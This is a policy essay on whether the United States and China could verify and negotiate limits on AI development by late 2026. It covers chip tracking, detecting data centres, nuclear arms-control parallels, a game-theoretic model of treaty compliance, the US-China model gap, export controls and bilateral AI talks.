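Timed signals could reduce the number of visits. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip and measures how long the answer takes. Each chip has its own cryptographic key, so no other chip can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a quick answer therefore shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away.

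The United States wants these methods mainly to enforce its export controls. They would reveal little about chips that China makes for itself unless Chinese manufacturers built in the same functions and both governments trusted them.

**Checking workloads.** A count of chips shows how much calculation a site could do, but not what it did. The same 10,000 chips might spend three months training one model or answering customers' questions. One proposed check is to repeat small parts of a training run. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks a few of these intervals at random and repeats the calculation. If the results match the saved copies, the run probably happened as the developer described. Sensors also measure the site's electricity use, and the declared work has to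 account for all of it.

Anyone who obtained a model's weights could use the model without paying to train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests doing the checks on small groups of computers that both sides can physically guard.

### How small a site could they find?

A cheat would need a larger site if the two governments set a higher threshold. The table below assumes a 100-day run on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at 40 per cent of the chip's speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column is a rough judgement based on the findings in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

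| Threshold, in operations | H100s needed | Power | Chance of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | Low |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | Low |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 30 MW | High, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | High, even if the owner tries to hide it |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them cap training compute, two at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The level of the cap greatly affects whether anyone could find a secret training run. A violator could also spread the run over a year, which would cut the number of chips needed by almost three-quarters.

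Data centres below about 10 MW are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

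They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on that single analysis. It may also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one somewhere in China. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown. But intelligence agencies may have much better methods than the public studies describe.

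Sales records could fill some of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only the data centres that house about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. That is more than enough for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. However, a cheat would have to gather hundreds of thousands of them without anyone noticing the building or its electricity use, or find a way to train across many smaller sites.

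### Baker's early case for optimism

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, asked whether nuclear arms control had already overcome problems as hard as these. He compared treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US arms limits agreed with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure by the strongest inspection system for each kind of agreement. Weaker systems did worse. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first focused on the nuclear plants that governments declared, and it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

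Baker then considered an AI treaty that would cover only training on large numbers of specialised chips and rely on checks built into those chips. He expected governments to worry about secrets, cost and the lack of precedent. For each worry, he looked for a nuclear treaty in which governments had accepted something at least as difficult. For example, the two superpowers had told each other where their missile bases were, which seems at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. He roughly estimated that AI inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. Governments had also built their strongest inspection systems by expanding weaker ones.

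His optimism depended on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the models and data on them. Governments would have to set up a modest system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly if they later wanted a treaty.

The comparison is useful but leans towards optimism, because Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if governments once adopted a system that succeeded despite it. That standard leaves out cases such as anti-satellite weapons, where worries about inspection helped to prevent a treaty. As Baker acknowledges, the inspection systems' good record is also limited evidence, because few governments are known to have attempted a serious violation. He expected governments to accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they took AI's dangers more seriously.

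### Which tools existed by 2026?

Neither of Baker's preparations was complete by 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. The table combines its ratings with those from the other technical studies.

| Status | Tools |
|---|---|
| Available | Satellite images, visits by inspectors, power meters, cloud companies' billing records, whistleblower programmes |
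| In testing or development | Timed location checks, registers of chips |
| Missing in a form that a hostile state could not easily defeat | Meters on chips that count operations, proof of what a large training run did, devices that check the data passing between chips |

The available tools work best when the computers' owner cooperates. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with about 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against someone trying to disguise the work. H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's low-level software might be able to falsify the counts.

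Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become common enough to be useful. A programme that began in 2026 would finish in the early 2030s. By then, China or other countries might be making advanced chips in more places, which would make the chips harder to track.

Baker and colleagues suggest that engineers could avoid some of this wait by attaching external monitoring devices to existing chips, either to copy the data passing between them or to measure their electricity use. Their RAND working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review, describes six largely separate ways of checking compliance. Three use technology on or near the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. The human methods need little new technology, but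 it's unclear how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and kept the group small. The technical methods would probably remain open to cheating until researchers solved a long list of problems.

Location checks had made the most visible progress. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers had tried a rudimentary version on H100s and that Nvidia was developing its own for newer chips. They estimate that the necessary network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a trivial amount for the industry. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

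This could become the modest early system that Baker wanted, although the United States was building it to keep chips away from China rather than to reassure China about American behaviour. Western governments did not independently measure training compute even within their own borders. Ansari notes that the EU's law, an American order that President Trump revoked in 2025, and Britain's voluntary arrangements all relied on companies' own reports.

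### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that as the technology improves, these gaps can grow and agreement can become harder. AI helps monitors catch cheating, but it also helps them extract secrets from information that looked harmless when a government agreed to share it. For example, a laboratory might report only the total computing it uses each week. Over a year, those reports could show how often it starts new experiments and how often its equipment fails. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, they might also suggest when it will finish its next model. The other side can store the reports and analyse them again years later with better tools.

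A government that fears spying will share less. Its rival then has more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand closer inspection. Closer inspection makes the first government more afraid of spying, so it becomes even more reluctant to share. Daley compares these opponents to those who argued against a test ban by pointing out that underground explosions could be muffled. Opponents of an AI treaty would have many similar arguments, since they could cite any way to hide or divide a training run as a reason to call the whole agreement unverifiable.

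This mechanism is plausible, but Daley has no AI negotiation to test it against, and the Cold War record is mixed. Better satellites helped make the 1972 agreements possible, but better seismology did not produce a full test ban in 1963. Daley's argument applies best to monitoring that produces detailed records from inside a data centre. It applies much less to satellite photographs, which either side can take without permission.

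He wants engineers to design systems that separate proof of compliance from other information, and that let the inspected country check what its inspectors have collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole treaty. He also proposes that experts from both countries test possible methods before their governments take fixed positions. A scientific group did similar work on the nuclear test ban but took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

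### What training compute fails to measure

Governments care about what an AI model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. Even with perfect monitoring, a limit on training compute would not necessarily stop capabilities from growing, just as the 1972 limits on launchers did not stop the growth in warheads.

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. If the computing needed halved each year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁶ a little over three years later. On the assumptions used above, a site training it in secret would then need 29 MW instead of 290 MW, and faster chips would reduce that further. Governments could lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would be harder to check and would cover more companies.

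Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. Ansari lists several ways to do this:

- They can give an existing model a short period of extra training that stays below the threshold.
- They can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
- They can start with a small model and enlarge it later.
- They can let a finished model spend more computing on each answer, which often improves its results.

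Splitting training between sites is another way around a limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, so they don't yet show that a cheat could train one of the most capable models this way. But they weaken any plan for checking compliance that relies on finding one enormous building.

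Direct limits on capabilities would be even harder to check. If a tester gets a model to help design a weapon, the model has that ability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way or someone may add the ability later with further training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with the position of nuclear inspectors, who could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted.

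### Companies, other countries and copied models

The superpowers owned their missiles, but private companies own most of the American data centres that an AI treaty would cover. These companies have commercial secrets to protect from each other as well as from China. Cold War inspectors sometimes visited companies too, including a maker of rocket motors in Utah, but its plant there worked mainly for the government. A cloud company may serve thousands of unrelated customers from the same building. Some of those customers may be intelligence agencies or armed forces, which would make inspection more dangerous. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites.

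The United States and China can't monitor every relevant chip by themselves, because many are in other countries. Companies can rent chips remotely, so an American or Chinese developer could train a model in the Gulf or South-East Asia without moving any hardware. The INF Treaty needed help from the countries that hosted the missiles, but there were only a few such countries, and each was allied with the United States or the Soviet Union. An AI treaty would need cooperation from every country with enough chips to matter.

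Other countries could also make the treaty easier to check, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track most new chips from the start, but they would not find chips that had already been sold.

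Trained models are the hardest part to control, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch workers destroy missiles, but no inspector could be sure that a developer had deleted the last copy of a model. Some companies publish their weights deliberately. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and other large companies were offering it within weeks. Daley's rule would have covered a training run like R1's only if it exceeded the threshold, and even then would have given warning of the training without preventing anyone from using the model. The other side would have to detect a violation during the weeks or months of training, because afterwards copies of the model could already be in many places.

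### Can governments count and cap AI?

In July 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy published a much broader criticism, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal document and a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They argue that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

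Dodge and Hochberg are right about how people use finished models, but they are much less convincing about chips and data centres. Ansari lists three reasons why governments and researchers chose computing power as the thing to regulate: it needs visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to it, and they can measure it. Dodge and Hochberg partly agree, since they recommend strict export controls to deny China advanced chips. These controls also require governments to know where chips are and who is using them. If nobody could track chips well enough for a treaty, export controls probably wouldn't work either.

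They can reply that restricted chips get past export controls, and they give good examples. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that allegedly held restricted chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls can still do some good even if they miss many chips, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that imperfect checks are worthwhile because they make cheating more expensive. But inspections under a treaty limiting the most powerful models would need to catch every violation large enough to matter, which is a higher standard.

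Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would break a treaty while American courts would make the United States comply. This is more a reason to demand strong verification than to think verification impossible. The United States would not accept only company reports and an occasional visit.

### Which limits could they have checked?

The answer differs greatly from one kind of limit to another. These are rough judgements from the public evidence.

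| Possible limit | Could the other side have checked it by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| No new data centres above about 100 MW | Mostly, by satellite |
| A shutdown of all declared AI data centres | Yes, with power meters and inspectors |
| No undeclared training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Partly: it would probably find a huge secret site, but could not be sure what known sites were doing |
| No undeclared training runs above 10²⁵ operations | No |
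| No models with a particular dangerous capability | No |
| No use of existing models for a particular purpose | No, except by chance or through informants |

A shutdown is easier to check than a limit on what the chips may do, for much the same reason that a ban on missiles was easier to check than a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as the last resort, because an inspector can confirm that a data centre is off without understanding its software. But a shutdown would also stop much harmless and profitable work, and hidden sites could keep running.

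Most proposed red lines concern capabilities, behaviour or uses, which are the hardest things to check. The negotiators of 1963 and 1972 faced a similar difficulty and chose limits they could check with the instruments they had. In 2026 the closest equivalent would have been a limit on the size of data centres, measured by their electricity supply. The United States and China could have checked such a limit reasonably well with satellites and a few inspections. But it would have restrained dangerous models only crudely, and both governments would have had to restrict an industry in which they were encouraging enormous investment.

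## Did either side expect to win the AI race?

Better monitoring helps only if both governments want a limit. Daley accepts that verification cannot make them want one, and he thinks they plausibly would only if neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Under his proposal for declared training runs, the side that was behind would welcome warning of its rival's progress, but a leader that expected to win outright would have no reason to provide it.

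A simple repeated game shows how much this expectation matters compared with the time it takes to catch a cheat.

### When does it pay to keep a limit?

Suppose two governments agree to a limit and decide every month whether to keep it. While both keep it, each gets a payoff of *R* a month. A government that cheats gets *T* a month, which is more than *R*, until the other side finds out after *k* months. The agreement then ends for good, both sides race, and each gets *P* a month. Governments care less about the future than the present, so they value a payoff next month at only a fraction *d* of the same payoff this month.

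A government that complies gets *R* for ever. One that cheats gets *T* for *k* months and *P* after that. Adding up the discounted payoffs shows that complying is at least as good when:

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The left side shrinks as the detection delay grows, because later punishment deters less. The right side grows when there is more to gain from cheating or when a race looks less unpleasant. The table uses invented numbers, with *R* at 3 and *d* at 0.9.

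| Situation (illustration) | *T* | *P* | Longest delay at which complying still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating brings a modest gain | 5 | 1 | 6 months |
| Cheating brings a large gain | 20 | 1 | 1 month |
| Cheating brings a very large gain | 30 | 1 | None: even one month is too long |
| Modest gain, but a race would be disastrous | 5 | −5 | 15 months |
| Modest gain, and the government likes its chances in a race | 5 | 2.5 | 2 months |
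| The government prefers a race to a limit | 5 | 4 | No agreement, even if it could catch cheats at once |

How much a government values the race depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. Suppose winning is worth 10 a month and losing is worth −8. A government that puts its chances at 50 per cent values the race at 1, as in the first row, and prefers a limit. At 65 per cent it values the race at 3.7, more than the 3 it would get from a limit that both sides kept perfectly. If its rival agrees about the odds, the rival values the race at −1.7 and badly wants a limit. But if each side thinks it has a 65 per cent chance, which cannot be true of both, both refuse a limit.

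The model simplifies by assuming that the two sides face the same payoffs, that they always discover cheating after a fixed time, and that one violation ends the agreement, although the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated a treaty without ending it. Its most serious flaw is the assumption that the victim can always retaliate by racing again. A cheater with a decisive lead, meaning one so large and lasting that the other side could no longer catch up or retaliate, would have nothing to fear from discovery.

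Even a fairly small chance of such a lead changes the result. In the first row, with a delay of three months, cheating is the better choice if there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that discovery comes too late and the cheat gets 10 a month for ever. Cutting the delay to one month raises that threshold only to about 20 per cent, although faster discovery would also make it harder for the cheat to get that far ahead.

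### How far behind were Chinese models?

Most broad estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then. CAISI (2026) judged that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model, released in June, with an American model from the previous December. On hacking tasks,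 GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February.

Some figures suggested a much closer race. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, that top Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. Seven weeks later the lead looked large again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading American model scored 65 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model scored 47.

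| Comparison | When | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many tests | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, the developer's tests | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, US government tests | June 2026 | About 6 months; 4 on hacking |
| LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks | October 2026 | 3 per cent |
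| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 18 points out of the leader's 65 |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on a well-known set of difficult science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on an unpublished test that required them to rewrite programs in another language. The science questions leave little room for a better model to score higher, and developers can prepare more easily for a public test than for a secret one. The 3 per cent figure has a similar weakness, since it came from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark. Artificial Analysis had also changed its methods shortly before the November scores, so those scores don't show that China suddenly fell behind.

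Both testers also had an interest in the results. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes it as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". DeepSeek had an obvious reason to choose tests that made its models look good. But Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's estimates, which makes six to eight months more believable than two.

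A company choosing a cheap model and a government worried about cyberattacks could reasonably disagree about who was winning. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is an example. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. In a test that involved building a coffee shop website, Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and the Anthropic model $48.99. However, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest models at hacking.

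### Was the American lead decisive?

The United States was ahead in AI, but nothing in the measured gap suggests that China could no longer catch up. The United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, yet it led by only about six and a half months. If the lead were already reinforcing itself, the gap should have been growing steadily, and the estimates don't show that.

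One reason is that computing power has diminishing returns. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If each step took four times as much, for example, a country with 16 times its rival's computing power would be only two steps ahead, and giving up half of that power would shrink its lead by only half a step.

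China also benefits from being second. Its companies can copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and can train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that if China could not follow the United States in these ways, it would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow China too. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it. Restricting American companies' computing would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk doubts it would eliminate it.

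That estimate weakens the argument that the United States cannot slow down without a treaty. It doesn't rule out a decisive lead later, because the forecast of one concerns systems more powerful than any released in 2026. If AI became able to do most AI research by itself, or to disable a rival's computers and weapons, a six-month lead could matter far more than before. Daley accepts that a large enough lead might be decisive. Past gaps can't show whether he is right. The comparisons also cover only released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

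### What did leaders mean by winning?

American officials plainly wanted to win, but that does not mean they expected a decisive lead. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". In Paris that February, Vice President Vance told an international summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

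Sacks's remark expresses more worry about losing a small lead than confidence in a large one. Someone who thought the American lead was secure would not care much about a month. A month would matter to him if he thought that whoever was ahead at some later point would gain a lasting advantage. A government that thinks this way will be very afraid of a rival cheating, even if it isn't sure it would win a race.

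"Winning" could also mean something more ordinary, such as selling more chips and models than China. Dodge and Hochberg, who want a tougher policy, complain that the American plan mentions China only twice and ignores Beijing's political aims. They also object to the claim in the 2026 National Defense Strategy that a "decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans but that China can accept. That claim is hard to reconcile with a belief that one country will soon dominate the other.

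American chip sales also suggest that Washington was not convinced the race would soon produce a permanent winner. The government allowed Nvidia to ship some of its H20 chips to China in August 2025, and small quantities of the better H200 to selected Chinese customers from February 2026, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). The H200 sales brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, but a government that expected a permanent winner soon would be unlikely to sell its rival even a small amount of the equipment needed to compete.

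There is less evidence about Chinese leaders' expectations. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) celebrated the 3 per cent figure as the smallest gap on record. The Fudan scholar in Global Times wrote that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technologies. Both articles are consistent with a government that expects to catch up rather than dominate. They also fit Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that most influential advisers in Beijing doubted AGI was near. But China Daily is a state newspaper too, and neither outlet shows what leaders believe in private.

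The public record therefore does not show that either government was confident of a decisive victory. It does show that Washington was determined to stay ahead and that some officials thought small differences in timing could matter a great deal. This may have been enough to prevent an agreement, since a government can refuse a limit for even a modest chance of a decisive lead.

### Who would gain from a limit?

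American and Chinese writers each warned that an AI treaty would favour the other side. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants arms control partly because it is behind in models and chips, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. In Global Times, the Fudan scholar warned that the United States could use the language of arms control to write its technological advantage into international rules.

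Each could be right about a different kind of limit. Suppose the United States has 16 units of computing power and China has one.

| Limit (illustration) | What changes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | The ratio stays at 16 to 1 | The United States |
| Equal ceiling of 4 units | The United States gives up 12 units, and China can add 3 | China |
| No training run larger than any so far | China can catch up in size, while the United States cannot go further | China |
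| Advance notice of the largest runs | The leader gives away more about its plans | Mostly China |
| Ban on one dangerous practice that neither relies on | Little | Neither |

The same rule can therefore affect the two sides differently. A freeze favors the country that is ahead, while a common ceiling favors the one behind, much as different ways of counting missiles favored different sides in 1972. Drawing on Schelling, Weisiger (2024) describes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* how rivals both benefit from avoiding a costly competition, but each wants terms that leave it in the strongest position. If one side looks eager for an agreement, the other may demand more. Weisiger was writing about nuclear weapons, but the same difficulty could arise in AI even if both governments wanted a limit and could verify it.

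Dodge and Hochberg go further and conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny China the equipment it needs. But even if China joined a treaty only when it expected a comparative advantage, as they predict, the United States could negotiate terms that gave it advantages as well. The Pentagon's leaders supported the ABM Treaty because they thought it held back the Soviet Union more than the United States. Dodge and Hochberg can answer that China would cheat while the United States complied, but then their case depends on detecting violations rather than on who is ahead.

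*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, a week before a summit between Trump and Xi, recommends talking to China without signing anything. It cites two historical cases as warnings. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty system, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. R Street argues that in both cases the country that kept its word was left at a disadvantage.

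Japan announced its departure, so nobody had to detect it, but rebuilding a fleet took years, a delay that the model leaves out. What matters is the total time needed to notice a violation and respond to it. For AI, this depends heavily on how the limit is designed. If the United States dismantled its largest data centres, it would need a long time to recover after China left a treaty. It could resume training much sooner if it had kept them and used the chips to answer customers' questions instead of training larger models.

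R Street's examples are less convincing as a case against all treaties. The biological weapons convention gave governments no way to inspect for violations, so the Soviet breaches are a warning against limits that nobody can check. R Street leaves out the ABM and INF treaties, which both sides could check much better. It also claims that nobody could distinguish an AI programme that complied with a treaty from one that did not. This is a serious objection to banning particular capabilities, but a much weaker one to capping the size of data centres.

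### Chip controls as leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) draw a different conclusion from China's weaker position. They argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it would leave China permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to bring about a deal.

The United States had a powerful means of doing so in its export controls on AI chips, which it tightened in November 2026. Earlier rules required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in another country. The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November to close this gap, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions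 on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a US rule that requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. It also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which American officials consider likely routes for diverting chips.

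The threshold for requiring a licence is low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. In 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Three of the four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would allow larger training runs than that. The licence requirement gives Washington control over computing that those three proposals would leave alone, although it is not a ban.

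These controls seem to have had some effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It suggests that the controls and American companies' stronger defences against distillation could together widen the gap to nine months. DeepSeek was moving to Huawei chips, but Huawei's next chip was due to have only about 4% of the speed of Nvidia's latest on one common measure.

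In the repeated game, chip controls lower China's payoff from an open race. If that payoff falls from 1 to −5, China can tolerate a detection delay of 15 months instead of six, so it should be more willing to accept a limit. But the same controls raise the American payoff by making the United States more likely to win, which can give it less reason to offer a limit.

Leverage works only if its holder is willing to trade it away. Nixon accepted tight limits on his missile defence programme in return for limits on Soviet missiles. The Commerce Department presented its chip rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, which suggests it wanted to deny China computing power rather than to bargain. The department also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was expected to lead the AI talks with China, so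 he was well placed to offer a trade, but this doesn't show that he meant to.

Salib and Goldstein's premise also limits what the threat can achieve. If China will not accept permanent second place, the United States has to offer it a path to equality as well as relief from pressure. A government that defines success as staying ahead would find it very hard to offer that path. Waiting would also weaken the threat, because the controls will matter less as China makes better chips of its own. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold on the necessary technology has a half-life of five to ten years, though Claude largely wrote that part of their article.

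### Do rivals need to be equal?

The United States had about seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban in 1963, so rivals don't need to be equal in everything to accept a limit. The treaty did not limit warheads, and the American lead was not decisive. The Soviet Union could still have killed millions of people in a nuclear war, and American leaders could not be confident of destroying every Soviet weapon first. A freeze usually requires parity, but almost any agreement requires that neither side have a decisive lead, because a side that is about to become unbeatable has little to gain from restraint.

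By this standard, not every AI limit required the United States and China to have equal computing power. They could have agreed to ban a narrow practice, such as letting AI agents attack outside computers during tests, and still competed in everything else. Such a ban would have been hard to verify, but neither side would have had to accept second place. A freeze on computing power would have been much harder to agree on, because the United States had so much more of it.

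The test ban also helped each side protect a lead in some type of weapon, and an AI agreement could conceivably have done something similar. The United States led in the most powerful models, which companies usually keep on their own servers. China led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Tom's Hardware ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among these in November 2026. A limit on the largest training runs would have hurt American companies more, while a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would have hurt Chinese companies more. An agreement with both limits would have required each side to give something up, although it could not have recalled models people had already downloaded.

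## Did fear, politics and diplomacy push towards an AI limit by December 2026?

The United States and China could have agreed on a narrow limit without first settling who was ahead in AI. Their officials discussed AI several times from May 2024, and their presidents reached a few understandings about it, but none was a binding limit.

### What the two governments agreed

| When and where | What they agreed | Did it limit AI? |
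|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing: officials exchanged views | No |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | One use, without legal force |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold new talks on AI safety | No |
| September 2026, Washington | To hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | No |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | Some uses, without legal force or a written text |

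The Geneva meeting was the two governments' first official meeting on AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This was probably an easy promise, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

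Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials were arguing by July that the talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That argument may have been a good way to win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gave Chinese delegates a reason to say little.

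In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments also promised a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither made clear which incidents would be serious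 enough to report, or what a report would contain.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

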